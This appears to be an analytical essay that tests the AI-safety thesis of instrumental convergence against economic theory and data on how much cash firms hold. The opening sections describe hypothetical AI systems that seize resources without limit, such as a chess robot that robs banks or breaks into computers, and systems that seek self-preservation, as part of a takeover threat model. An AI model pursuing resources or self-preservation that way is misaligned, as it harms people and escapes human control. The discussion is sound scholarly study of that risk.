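# Do goal-directed organisations accumulate flexible resources? Evidence from corporate cash, and what it suggests about AI agents

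## The claim about resources, and why firms can test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals as steps towards them. Acquiring resources is the standard example, because money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal. The thesis grew out of writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports the worry that a system with a harmless-looking goal could end up competing with people for the things they need. Its wording doesn't restrict it to machines, though, and firms also have aims, make plans and gather resources. Firms that sell shares to the public have to disclose how much cash they hold, and economists have studied those figures for decades. They have a fairly precise theory of when a firm gains by holding cash and when it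 should hand the money to its owners, and a good deal of evidence on how real firms behave.

### The thesis and its three strengths

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms. Money would also help, as Omohundro noted in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), because it can buy chess books and tutoring. So the robot acquires a subgoal of getting more of both. Because its goal gives no weight to anything except chess, breaking into computers and robbing banks are acceptable ways to get them.

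The 2013 essay also includes a rule familiar to economists. Omohundro wrote that a rational system shifts resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same amount to its expected success in any of them. Applied to money, this implies that a rational system stops adding to its reserve once another dollar held there would add less to its expected success than a dollar put to use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

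Resource acquisition is one of five such intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology. He argued that even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition. After making the paperclips, the agent could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would carry on as long as it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing to get the resources.

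Much of the argument depends on that last condition, as Bostrom acknowledged. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or turn raw resources into something useful, may often gain too little from acquiring more to justify the effort. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. Firms have to pay for their resources, and their rivals are roughly as capable as they are. Evidence from firms therefore helps test the thesis under ordinary scarcity and competition. It is much less informative about Bostrom's most extreme case, a single superintelligence with no rivals and easy access to a whole universe of resources.

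Bostrom's two halves can come apart, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated them and added a stronger claim:

- **Goal Realization**: certain resources would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. Money would help most people with most of what they want.
- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of agents will actually go after those resources. Most people try to get paid every month.
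- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of agents will go after them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people seek control of the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because the prospect does not appeal to them.

Thorstad separates the claims because agents usually have several goals at once. He wrote that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, though he would find the money useful, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fail, including the mathematical "power-seeking theorems".

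Data on firms bear most directly on Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about behaviour, because a year-end cash balance records what an organisation did. They also bear on Goal Realization, because the price investors put on a firm can show whether an extra dollar inside it adds more than a dollar to its value. They offer almost no evidence on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because firms operate under laws and no firm in the cash data was ever in a position to disempower humanity. The AI researcher Katja Grace has used this fact to argue against expecting catastrophe from AI. Firms can still provide evidence about how far accumulation goes and what stops it.

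### From cash to specialised plant

Bostrom and Omohundro had very general resources in mind. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter. A firm's resources are more mundane, and some are more flexible than others. A resource is flexible if its holder can easily put it to many uses.

Cash is at the flexible end. The same million dollars can meet a payroll, settle a lawsuit or buy a competitor, and nobody has to decide in advance which. (In company accounts "cash" normally includes short-term investments that the firm can sell within days.)

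A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a set limit when the firm asks. In their research survey *Corporate Liquidity Management*, Almeida, Campello and colleagues (2013) judged bank credit lines the best all-round substitute for cash. They rated general debt capacity, meaning room to borrow that no bank has yet promised to fill, as weaker protection when things go badly. But banks may cancel even a promised line just when outside money is most valuable to the firm, as Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*.

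Equipment that others would buy is even less flexible. A haulage company can sell its lorries to another, but the sale takes time, and a seller in a hurry gets a poor price. Specialised plant, such as a production line built for one company's product, is the least flexible, because it may be worth a great deal to that company but little more than scrap to anyone else.

The order matters because resources along this scale can substitute for one another. Opler and colleagues reasoned that a firm needs less cash if it can raise money by selling assets at little cost, and should hold more if most of its assets are specific to the firm. A diversified company should also need less, because it can sell a division outside its core business. Cash alone is therefore an imperfect measure of a firm's reserves. A company with little cash but a large, dependable credit line may be better prepared for a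 bad year than one with plenty of cash but little dependable credit. A firm that spends its cash on a factory still has resources, but in a less flexible form.

### What a firm can do with a spare dollar

A balance sheet lists a firm's assets on one side and the claims on them on the other. Those claims are the firm's debts and its equity, which is whatever remains for the owners after the debts. Textbooks often lump all the assets together as the firm's "project". Bolton, Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, observed that a chief financial officer looks at a balance sheet with cash listed separately from the operating assets that produce the firm's income.

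A firm that ends the year with a dollar it does not need for its bills can invest it in operating assets, keep it as cash, or pay it out. It can pay lenders by repaying debt, or owners through dividends or share buybacks.

The choice between keeping the dollar and paying it to owners is the most informative one for testing instrumental convergence. If the firm's final goal is to enrich its owners, a dividend achieves that goal directly, as a finished paperclip does for an agent that wants paperclips. Cash kept in the firm benefits the owners only through what it later makes possible, so it is an almost purely instrumental holding, and we can measure it from the firm's accounts.

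The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that the way a firm finances itself does not affect its value in perfect capital markets. "Perfect" means, roughly, that the firm can raise money at any moment at a fair price, with no fees or taxes, from investors who know as much as its managers do. Under these conditions, it makes no difference how much cash the firm keeps.

Bolton and colleagues put the result for cash in a few lines. A firm starts with cash *w* and can invest an amount *I*, which will bring in *f(I)*. Each further dollar invested brings in less than the one before, and the interest rate is zero. Since outside money is free to raise, the firm invests up to the point where the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, or *f′(I)* = 1. Call that amount *I₀*. The whole firm is then worth

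*w* + *f(I₀)* − *I₀*.

In this sum, each extra dollar of cash adds one dollar to the firm's value. The rest of the value, which Bolton and colleagues call enterprise value, depends only on the project. In their numerical example, *f(I)* is *I* to the power 0.7, so the firm invests about 0.30 and the project adds about 0.13 to its value. These figures are the same whether the firm starts with 0.30 in cash or none, because a firm with no cash raises the 0.30 from investors.

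Opler and colleagues made the same point with borrowed money. Take an invented firm with assets of $100 million that borrows another $10 million and leaves it in the bank:

| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 20 |
| Operating assets | 90 | 90 |
| Debt | 40 | 50 |
| Equity | 60 | 60 |

The firm has doubled its cash, but its owners are no richer. Someone who looked only at the first row would think the firm had accumulated a lot of resources.

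In the benchmark, a firm is indifferent between holding a lot of cash and holding none. But if holding cash has any cost, such as a lower return than the owners could earn elsewhere, the firm should hold none. A lasting reserve therefore has to be explained by something the benchmark leaves out. Outside money may be expensive or slow to arrive, or managers may want the firm to hold more cash than its owners do. Almeida and colleagues trace the first explanation to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1936 that a firm's decisions about liquidity would be irrelevant if financial markets worked as well as people usually assume.

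This complicates the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a way that bank robbery does not. In the Modigliani–Miller world money is still useful, but even a firm with a single goal and no scruples would have no reason to store it, because it could get money whenever it needed to. Stockpiling a useful resource makes sense only if it might be hard to get later. Firms in that world would still want to be richer, since a profitable firm is better off than an unprofitable one in any market. Corporate cash is therefore evidence about when agents hold resources in reserve, a narrower question than whether they want more of them.

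### In what sense a firm has a goal

A firm is not a single mind, and its "goal" is shorthand for at least three things that need not agree.

Shareholders have the simplest aim. Finance theory assumes they want to maximise the firm's value, and most models of corporate cash start from that assumption.

But managers make the decisions, and they have their own aims. Opler and colleagues noted that managers tend to like cash more than shareholders do, because it makes the firm safer and gives them more freedom to act. Their study opens with a dispute of this kind, in which people who wanted different things negotiated the point at which a firm would stop accumulating cash. In February 1996 the investor Kirk Kerkorian agreed to stop trying to take over the carmaker Chrysler for five years. As part of the deal, Chrysler promised to return to its shareholders any cash and marketable securities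 above a target of $7.5 billion.

Competition can also make firms look purposeful, whatever the people inside them intend. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. He argued that markets similarly leave only the profitable firms in business, whatever reasoning each firm used.

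In his March 2008 talk at AGI-08 (transcript posted in 2009), Omohundro made a related argument about AI. He said that competitors exploit irrational behaviour, so markets and evolution both push agents towards rationality. Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if none of them is trying hard. Schaffer later qualified the idea further in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, which showed that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximising rivals by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more.

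One of these results, from Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), directly concerns reserves. They modelled an entrepreneur with risky earnings who chooses how much to pay out to investors. An entrepreneur who maximises the expected value of those payments, with later payments counting for less, is certain to go bankrupt eventually. Blume and Easley explained why in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). The best payout policy for the owners caps the firm's reserves, and a long enough run of losses will bankrupt any firm whose reserves are capped. Other policies give the firm some chance of surviving forever. Dutta and Radner concluded that if new firms are varied enough, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that were not maximising profit.

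The amount of cash that is best for a firm's owners can therefore differ from the amount that is best for its survival. If real markets resemble this model, old firms may hold more cash than their owners' interests justify without any manager having intended it, so a large cash balance is weak evidence about anyone's intentions. For the same reason, the average firm's cash balance is not a reliable guide to how much a rational agent would hold.

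The main limit on the comparison is that most firms have the same final goal, at least officially, while convergence is a claim about agents whose goals differ. If ten thousand companies that all want to enrich their shareholders also all hold cash, that is evidence about only one goal. Firms do pursue that goal in different ways, and an airline and a drug company both find cash useful despite needing quite different things. But evidence from different final goals has to come from elsewhere, such as non-profits. Firms' circumstances vary a great deal: how much outside money costs them, how uncertain their income is, and how easily their owners can insist on being paid. Because the goal is roughly fixed, these differences help show when a resource is worth holding, but they reveal little about how many different goals would lead an agent to hold it.

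## How much cash a value-maximising firm should hold

The simplest reason for a firm to hold cash is that its income and bills arrive on different days. *The Transactions Demand for Cash* (Baumol, 1952) treats cash like stock in a warehouse. Suppose a firm spends *T* dollars a year, keeps its spare money in investments that earn interest *i*, and pays a broker a fee *b* each time it sells some for cash. Its cheapest plan is to withdraw √(2*bT*/*i*) at a time. *A Model of the Demand for Money by Firms* (Miller and Orr, 1966) replaces Baumol's steady payments with random ones and finds that a firm with more variable cash flows should hold more cash on average.

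These models mainly explain how a firm divides its liquid wealth between a bank balance and investments it can sell quickly. Company accounts count many of those investments as cash, so we still need to explain why a firm should keep the money at all instead of giving it to its owners. Bolton and colleagues start with the cost of external financing, which is zero in the Modigliani–Miller benchmark.

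### What one more dollar is worth

The external financing cost is what a firm loses in fees, delay and unfavourable terms when it raises money from outside, and it can be large. *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management* (Bolton, Chen and Wang, 2011) cites an estimate that underwriting, legal and other transaction costs take 9% of the average share issue by a listed company and 15.1% of the average first-time issue. Investors also tend to treat a share issue as bad news. Another study cited in the paper found that share prices fell by 3% on average when firms announced an issue, and that the loss to shareholders equalled 31% of the size of the issue.

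Take again a firm that starts with cash *w*, invests *I* and gets back *f(I)* at the end of a single period. Now suppose that raising an amount *e* from outside costs *C(e)*, and that each further dollar costs at least as much to raise as the one before. The firm chooses *I* and *e* to maximise

*f(I)* + *w* − *I* − *C(e)*.

It raises only what its own cash cannot cover, so *e* equals *I* − *w* if the project needs more than the firm has, and zero otherwise. (The amount *e* does not appear on its own because the firm repays it at the end and the interest rate is zero.)

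If the firm is raising outside money, investing one more dollar brings in *f′(I)*. It costs the dollar itself plus the extra cost of raising it, *C′(e)*. The firm therefore expands the project until

*f′(I)* = 1 + *C′(e)*.

If this firm had one more dollar of its own, it could leave the project alone and raise a dollar less, which would save 1 + *C′(e)*. Or it could raise the same amount and invest the extra dollar, which would bring in *f′(I)*. The equation makes these two gains equal, so either one measures the marginal value of cash, which is how much one more dollar held inside the firm adds to its value. A firm is financially constrained when its marginal value of cash is above one, meaning that a dollar is worth more inside the firm than in its owners' hands.

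To the project from the benchmark example, *f(I)* = *I* to the power 0.7, Bolton and colleagues add a financing cost of *C(e)* = 0.09*e* + 0.02*e*². Raising the first dollar costs nine cents, and later dollars cost slightly more. Solving the equation for four starting amounts of cash gives these results:

| Cash *w* | Investment *I* | Outside money *e* | Marginal value of cash | Enterprise value |
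|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 1.099 | 0.106 |
| 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 1.095 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.061 | 0.129 |
| 0.35 | 0.305 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.131 |

With 0.10 in cash, the firm invests about a quarter less than the ideal amount of 0.305. Its enterprise value is about 0.015 below the benchmark of 0.131. Financing costs account for roughly three-quarters of that loss, and the rest is lost profit from the part of the project it gave up.

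A firm with 0.25 in cash has too little for the ideal project, but it raises nothing because the first outside dollar would cost it $1.09 and the next dollar of investment would bring in only $1.06. Any firm with between 0.23 and 0.30 in cash is in the same position. So a firm may be short of cash even if it never raises money from investors.

Once the firm has more than 0.305 in cash, a dollar is worth exactly a dollar whether it is inside or outside the firm. Money is useful to the firm at every level of cash in the table, but it is more useful inside the firm than outside only below 0.305. Requiring money to be more useful inside the firm than outside is a stricter test than Goal Realization, which requires only that a resource help with the goal.

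The constrained firms in this example save nothing, because they spend all their cash on the project immediately and the model ends before they face another expense. The model can explain a cash reserve only if it includes a later period in which the firm might run short.

### Keeping a dollar for later

The 2011 model, which the 2024 review presents in a simplified form, lets the firm operate indefinitely. The firm owns productive assets, or capital, that earn a random revenue. In the main numerical version this revenue averages 18% of capital a year after an adjustment for risk, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and a good year does not make another good year more likely. The firm can buy more capital or sell some, but changing the amount quickly is expensive. Its cash balance changes as follows:

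change in cash = revenue − investment spending + (*r* − *λ*) × cash + money raised − money paid out.

Here *r* is the interest rate that owners could earn on the money themselves, and *λ* is the carrying cost, which is the return they give up when the firm holds cash instead of paying it out. Bolton and colleagues set *r* at 6% a year and *λ* at 1%, so a dollar in the firm earns 5%. This gap can arise because companies generally pay a higher tax rate on interest than their shareholders do, or because managers might waste idle money.

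In the model, a firm with twice the capital faces the same choices at twice the scale, so only the ratio of cash to capital, *w*, matters. (The usual cash ratio divides cash by total assets, which include the cash itself, so a *w* of 0.19 corresponds to a cash ratio of about 16%.) The firm's value per unit of capital is *p(w)*, and the slope *p′(w)* is its marginal value of cash.

At any moment the firm is in one of three regions:

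- **Out of cash.** When *w* reaches zero, the firm must either close and sell its capital or pay the cost of raising new money.
- **Retaining.** While *w* is above zero but below a level *B*, the firm keeps everything it earns and does not spend. A dollar inside is worth more than a dollar outside.
- **Paying out.** *B* is the payout boundary. The firm pays every dollar above it to the owners.

In the retaining region, the firm saves cash that its current project does not yet need. Its motive is precautionary, since a shortfall or an opportunity may arise when outside money is costly.

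At the payout boundary, *p′(B)* = 1, so a dollar is worth the same inside the firm as outside. But this condition holds for any cap the firm adopts, including a poorly chosen one. If the firm pays out everything above $10 million and already holds exactly that much, it will pay the next dollar it receives to its owners, so that dollar is worth one dollar.

The best cap must also satisfy *p″(B)* = 0, a condition mathematicians call "super contact". It requires the marginal value of cash to have levelled off by the time it reaches one. If the cap is too low, the marginal value is still falling steeply when payouts begin, so a small loss just after a payout would make a dollar inside the firm worth noticeably more than a dollar paid out. The owners would have done better to leave the last payment in the firm. If the cap is too high, the marginal value drops below one before cash reaches the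 cap, so the firm is holding dollars that would be worth more to its owners if paid out.

In the harshest version of the model, the firm cannot raise outside money and must close when its cash runs out, at which point its capital sells for 90 cents on the dollar. The payout boundary is 0.22. When the firm has almost no cash left, one more dollar adds about $30 to its value, because that dollar might keep open a business worth considerably more than its capital would sell for. Bolton and colleagues found that a firm this close to closure sells its capital at a rate of more than 60% a year. It converts less flexible resources into cash at a heavy cost, even though its long-run prospects have not changed.

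The same reasoning applies to investment before things get that bad. Each dollar spent on equipment reduces the reserve by a dollar, so the true cost of the equipment is its price multiplied by the marginal value of cash. A firm that is low on cash therefore turns down projects it would accept if it had more.

### What moves the boundary

A firm that can issue new shares need not close when its cash runs out, and it can manage with a smaller reserve. Bolton and colleagues calculated the boundary for several cases, keeping the other numbers the same:

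| What the firm can do when cash runs out | Payout boundary (cash ÷ capital) | Equivalent cash ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it must close | 0.22 | 18% |
| Issue shares, at a fixed cost of 1% of its capital plus 6% of the amount raised | 0.19 | 16% |
| Issue shares, at a cost of 6% of the amount raised | 0.14 | 12% |
| Borrow up to 20% of its capital on a credit line, then issue shares at the 1% plus 6% cost | 0.08 | 7% |

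The firm pays the fixed cost however little it raises, so it issues shares rarely and in large amounts, about 6% of its capital each time. At that size, the fixed and proportional costs together come to more than a fifth of the money raised. In this case, an extra dollar is worth about $1.70 to a firm with no cash (*w* = 0), because it might let the firm avoid or delay the whole fee.

Without the fixed cost, the marginal value of cash never rises above 1.06, but the firm still saves up to 14% of its capital. Storing a dollar for a year costs one cent, so a moderate chance of avoiding a six-cent fee is enough to justify it. Even mild difficulty in getting a resource later can justify a large reserve if little is lost by storing it.

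*Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (2026) gives a similar result in a model of insurers. When outside equity becomes more expensive, insurers wait longer before paying dividends and let their reserves fall further before raising new capital.

The credit line has the largest effect in the table. The bank in the model charges 1.5 percentage points above the normal interest rate on whatever the firm borrows, and nothing on the unused part. The firm spends its own cash first, then borrows, and issues shares only when it has used up the line. With the line, the marginal value of cash at *w* = 0 falls from 1.69 to 1.01. A firm with no cash and no line sells off capital at a rate of 21% a year, while one with no cash and an unused line still invests at almost 12%.

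The drop in the boundary from 0.19 to 0.08 is easy to misread. At its boundary the firm with a credit line has 0.08 in cash and another 0.20 that it can borrow, or 0.28 in all. It holds less than half as much cash as the firm without a line but can call on about one and a half times as much money, because a bank is keeping most of the reserve for it. (Financial contracts that offset some of the firm's risks also lower the boundary.)

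In all these versions, the firm issues shares only after its cash and any credit line have run out, because issuing shares is assumed to cost the same next year as it does today. *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026) does not require the firm to wait. If the value of cash depends on future conditions as well as on current reserves, a firm may do better to raise money before its cash runs out. It then raises money when cash falls below a lower limit, pays owners when cash rises above an upper limit, and does neither in between.

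The 2011 paper also includes a simulation that bears on how to read data from real firms. In the version with a boundary of 0.19, the firm's cash averages 0.159 of its capital and is fairly close to the boundary most of the time. The marginal value of cash averages only 1.006. It is this low because the firm holds a reserve, but a researcher who measured it in a typical year might wrongly conclude that outside finance was no problem for the firm and that the reserve was pointless. The cost of outside money still lowers the firm's investment, which averages 10.4% of its capital a year, compared with 15.1% if outside money were free.

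### Which assumptions make the target finite

The theory predicts that a value-maximising firm will save until its cash reaches a certain ratio to its capital, and then stop. The prediction that it stops depends on two assumptions, that holding cash is costly and that the firm aims to get money to its owners. The other assumptions determine whether the firm should have a reserve at all, how large it should be and what form the payout rule takes.

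If outside finance is free, as in the Modigliani–Miller benchmark, any cost of carrying cash makes the best reserve zero. The cost of external finance is therefore the reason to hold a reserve, but it does not put an upper limit on the reserve's size.

With no carrying cost (*λ* = 0), Bolton and colleagues note, the firm would never pay out cash. Each extra dollar in reserve would make an expensive share issue slightly less likely. This benefit shrinks as the reserve grows but never reaches zero, so the firm would always gain by keeping another dollar. Bostrom attached the same condition to his paperclip-maker's unlimited acquisition of resources. In the cash model, a carrying cost of 1% a year is enough to limit the firm's target reserve to about a fifth of its capital.

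The carrying cost could be negative if a firm were better than its owners at finding investments. The firm might then profit from raising outside money just to invest it. This is the case in which a firm would have the most reason to raise outside money, but Bolton and colleagues leave it aside.

Cash can have a carrying cost even without taxes or wasteful managers. In *Precautionary Saving in a Financially-Constrained Firm* (Abel and Panageas, 2020), the owners discount the future at a higher rate than cash earns. One possible reason is that a catastrophe could end the firm however much cash it holds. If the yearly chance of this is 2%, the owners should add about two percentage points to their usual discount rate, because money left in the firm may disappear with it. A firm therefore has reason to save against losses that cash would help it survive, but to pay cash out to its owners sooner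 when it faces a threat that cash cannot avert.

How much cash a firm should hold depends on its final goal. Early actuaries judged an insurance company by its probability of ruin. *Optimal periodic dividend strategies for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2020) notes that, by this standard, a company should let its surplus grow to infinity, which real companies do not do. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed judging a company instead by the expected present value of the dividends it pays before it is ruined. Ruin is then bad only because it ends the dividends, and a company that never paid any would be worth nothing.

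De Finetti changed the insurer's goal but not its premiums or claims, and that change alone can make the reserve finite instead of unlimited. An agent that achieves its goal by giving resources away has a reason to stop saving, but one whose only goal is to survive has no such reason unless storing resources eventually threatens its survival. Dutta and Radner's result about which firms survive depends on this difference in goals.

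**No diminishing returns.** Suppose that every dollar invested in the one-period model returns $1.20, however much the firm has already invested. With the same financing costs as before, the firm raises outside money until the next dollar costs 20 cents to raise, which happens at *e* = 2.75. Its marginal value of cash is 1.20 however much cash it starts with, so it would always gain from having more. But it stores none, because every dollar earns more in the project. A low cash balance is therefore poor evidence that an organisation has no use for more resources.

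**Losses that last.** In the 2011 model a bad year does not make another one more likely. Abel and Panageas studied a firm whose troubles persist. It earns *G* a year during good spells and loses *L* a year during bad ones. It can never raise outside money, and if it runs out of cash during a bad spell it closes and its owners get nothing. Good spells end at a rate *a* per year, bad spells end at a rate *c*, and the owners discount the future at a rate *ρ*. If cash earns no interest, the firm should build a reserve only when

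*G*/(*ρ* + *a*) × *c*/*L* × *a*/(*ρ* + *a*) > 1.

From left to right, these factors are the value of another good spell, the chance per dollar that a small reserve lasts until that good spell begins, and a discount for the time before the next bad spell starts. When their product is one, the first dollar saved is worth one dollar.

A hypothetical firm earns $10 million a year in good spells. Good spells last five years on average, bad spells last one year, and the discount rate is 5%. If the firm loses $10 million a year in bad spells, the product is 3.2 and the firm should save. If it loses $35 million a year, the product is about 0.9, so the firm should save nothing, pay its earnings to its owners throughout the good spell and close when the bad one arrives. A million dollars of savings would keep the firm open for about five weeks in the first case but only ten days in the second, which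 is too short to justify saving the money.

In Abel and Panageas's model, as good and bad spells become more extreme around the same average, the best cash reserve rises from zero and later falls back to zero. Greater risk therefore does not always call for a larger reserve, contrary to what Miller and Orr and most later models imply. Among real firms, the riskier ones usually hold more cash. Abel and Panageas suggest that this is consistent with their model because the riskiest firms close soonest, so the surviving firms that economists measure are mostly those for which more risk does call for a larger reserve.

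**Sudden large losses.** The cash balance in the 2011 model changes continuously, and mathematicians have shown that a single payout boundary is the best policy in several models of that kind. But insurers can lose a large part of their surplus to a single claim. In *When are dividend barriers optimal?*, Miao (2026) proved that, within a broad class of claim-size distributions, only the exponential distribution guarantees that a single boundary is best for every profitable premium and every discount rate. The boundary may even change over time and with the time since the last claim.

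Miao showed that for every other distribution in the class, some combination of premium and discount rate breaks the rule. An insurer with a small surplus should then pay all of it out immediately, while one with a larger surplus should keep at least part. The small surplus may not cover a typical claim, in which case the owners do better to take the money before a claim arrives. So although we usually expect an agent to save when poor and spend when rich, the poorest agents can do better by spending. Bolton and colleagues point to related work in which firms that invest in large lumps may also need a more complicated rule than a single boundary.

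The target in the 2011 model is a ratio of cash to capital, so it limits how much cash a firm should hold for its size but not how large the firm should become. A firm that doubles its capital should also double its cash. Its productive assets do not become less productive as it acquires more of them, and only the expense of growing quickly slows it down. With the paper's numbers, the simulated firm hardly grows, because its average investment of 10.4% a year only just covers depreciation of about 10%. If raising outside money were free, the firm would invest 15.1% a year, double its capital roughly every 14 years, and hold no cash reserve.

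## How much cash firms hold, and which explanations fit the data

According to Bolton and colleagues, the median US public company outside the financial sector held 5.4% of its assets in cash and short-term investments in 1970 and 16.4% in 2022. The 75th percentile rose much further, from 10% to 48.8%, so in 2022 about a quarter of these companies held roughly half their assets or more in cash.

These reserves are large compared with what the theory predicts. In the 2011 model, a firm that can issue shares stops saving at a cash ratio of about 16%, and one that can never raise outside money stops at 18%. Those figures depend on the model's inputs, and a riskier business might justify more. But a quarter of companies hold well over twice the 18% figure, so either their circumstances are very different from those in the model or they hold cash for reasons not included in it.

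### Counting companies and counting dollars

Bolton and colleagues weight every company equally, so a drug start-up counts as much as a carmaker. *Financing R&D Spending* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, weights companies by their assets instead. On this measure, the mean cash ratio rose by 9.1 percentage points between 1990 and 2010, and the median rose by 8.2 points. Between 2020 and 2024, the latest year in the data, the mean fell by 3.4 points, the median by 1.3 and the 90th percentile by 14.9.

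In a hypothetical sample of ten companies, nine are young drug developers with $100 million of assets each, 60% of it in cash. The tenth is a carmaker with $50 billion of assets, 8% of it in cash. The average cash ratio is 55% if every company counts equally and 9% if companies are weighted by assets. If the carmaker spends half its cash on a factory, the weighted average falls to 5%, while the simple average falls by less than one percentage point.

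The simple figures therefore mostly describe small and medium-sized companies, while the weighted figures mostly describe very large ones. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents, so the simple figures, which count each company equally as one decision-maker, are the better guide to how commonly organisations build reserves. The weighted figures show how much of total corporate wealth owners have left in a flexible form.

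Research and development (R&D) spending rose as weighted cash ratios fell. Between 2013 and 2024, it grew by 2.0 percentage points of assets on average, and by 6.9 points at the 90th percentile. The St. Louis Fed economists see this as consistent with companies having saved partly to pay for later innovation, which now includes artificial intelligence. But the timing of the two trends is weak evidence that they are linked, and 2020 is a poor starting point for measuring the fall in cash ratios because companies rushed to raise cash at the start of the pandemic.

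### Much of the "cash" is bonds

The figures above come from the "cash and short-term investments" line in company accounts, which is a poor measure of flexible resources for the largest companies. In *The Savings of Corporate Giants*, Darmouni and Mota (2023) read the footnotes of about two hundred companies' annual reports for 2000 to 2021 to find out what these companies held.

Apple reported about $75 billion of cash and short-term investments in 2017, but its footnotes listed well over three times as much in financial assets, including roughly $150 billion of other companies' bonds. In 1994, the largest holder of liquid assets outside finance was Ford, with $13.8 billion, according to Opler and colleagues. Across the whole group, bonds made up 45% of financial assets in 2017, and cash-like holdings such as bank deposits and money market funds made up 44%. The group's financial assets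 had grown by about $1 trillion since 2007, and only around a third of that growth was cash-like.

The standard figures are therefore misleading in two ways. They leave out long-dated securities, so they understate how much wealth the largest companies had stored. They also combine bank deposits with short-dated bonds, although a company can spend a deposit immediately and may have to sell a bond when its price is low. Buying another company's bonds means lending it money, which looks more like investing wealth than keeping a reserve for emergencies.

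The holdings are also concentrated. Ten companies owned more than half the group's financial assets in 2017, and Apple alone owned 40% of the group's corporate bonds. Reported totals of trillions of dollars in corporate cash may therefore reflect decisions made at a few dozen companies.

### Do firms aim for a particular level?

The theory implies that a firm saves until its cash reaches a target. But cash could also be a by-product of good and bad years. According to the "financing hierarchy" view, a firm funds its spending from its own earnings if it can, borrows if it can't, and avoids issuing shares because investors suspect that managers issue shares when they are overpriced. Such a firm has no target for cash and is indifferent between putting a surplus in the bank and using it to repay debt.

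To see which account fits better, Opler and colleagues tested whether a rise in a firm's cash one year tended to reverse the next, using 10,441 US firms with at least five years of data between 1950 and 1994. They measured cash as a share of the firm's other assets, which gives slightly higher numbers than the usual cash ratio. If cash had no tendency to return to any level, the coefficient linking one year's change to the previous year's would be about zero. If each year's balance were an independent draw around a fixed level, it would be −0.5. For the median firm it was −0.242, so if the firm's ratio rose by 10 points one year, it tended to fall by about 2.4 points the next.

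Opler and colleagues acknowledged that a firm with no target would show the same pattern if its good years tended to come just before bad ones. They therefore estimated targets directly for 1,048 firms with complete records from 1971 to 1994, using three methods: a firm's own average over the previous five years, a prediction from its size and its industry's volatility, and a prediction from a longer list of characteristics. Depending on the method, firms closed between 21% and 33% of the gap to their target each year, a rate at which closing half the gap takes about two to three years.

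The hierarchy view fit the data about as well as the target view. When a firm's spending, dividends and debts falling due exceeded its operating cash flow by a dollar, it typically drew its cash down by about 22 cents. This relationship alone explained 13% of the variation in yearly changes in cash, compared with 14% for the best target model. Together they explained 27%, so they seem to describe different parts of firms' behaviour. Neither explains the remaining variation, nearly three-quarters of the total, and if firms do have cash targets, they follow them only loosely.

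One of these results fits poorly with value maximisation. For each dollar of surplus or deficit, cash changed by 12 to 17 cents at firms below their target and by 24 to 36 cents at firms above it. A firm with too much cash should pay out a surplus, but these firms apparently kept more of it than firms below target did. Opler and colleagues had predicted this pattern for managers who like keeping money in the firm but still act to fix a shortage. However, the estimate combines surpluses with deficits, so the higher figure may partly reflect firms using spare cash to cover deficits, which they have good reason to do.

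### Which firms hold more

Opler and colleagues also compared firms with each other, using 87,117 annual records from 1971 to 1994. The quarter with the least cash held an average of 1.3% of their other assets in cash, and the quarter with the most held 51%. Here is how the two groups differed on average:

| | Least cash | Most cash |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending, as a share of sales | 1.5% | 5.5% |
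| Market value of assets ÷ book value | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Volatility of the industry's cash flow, relative to assets | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| Investment in plant and equipment, relative to assets | 8.1% | 10.2% |

The cash-rich firms were also smaller. Most of these differences remained after Opler and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics, and they fit the precautionary motive well. Outsiders find research hard to judge, so a research company pays more to raise money from them. A high market value relative to book value suggests that a firm has good projects ahead, which it would have to give up if it ran short of cash. Firms that paid dividends held less cash than similar firms that did not, perhaps because they could raise money cheaply by cutting the dividend.

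Two of these results fit the hierarchy view poorly. Under that view, big firms should hold more cash relative to their size because they have usually been successful, and firms that spend heavily on research should hold less because they have less left over. Opler and colleagues mostly found the opposite in both cases.

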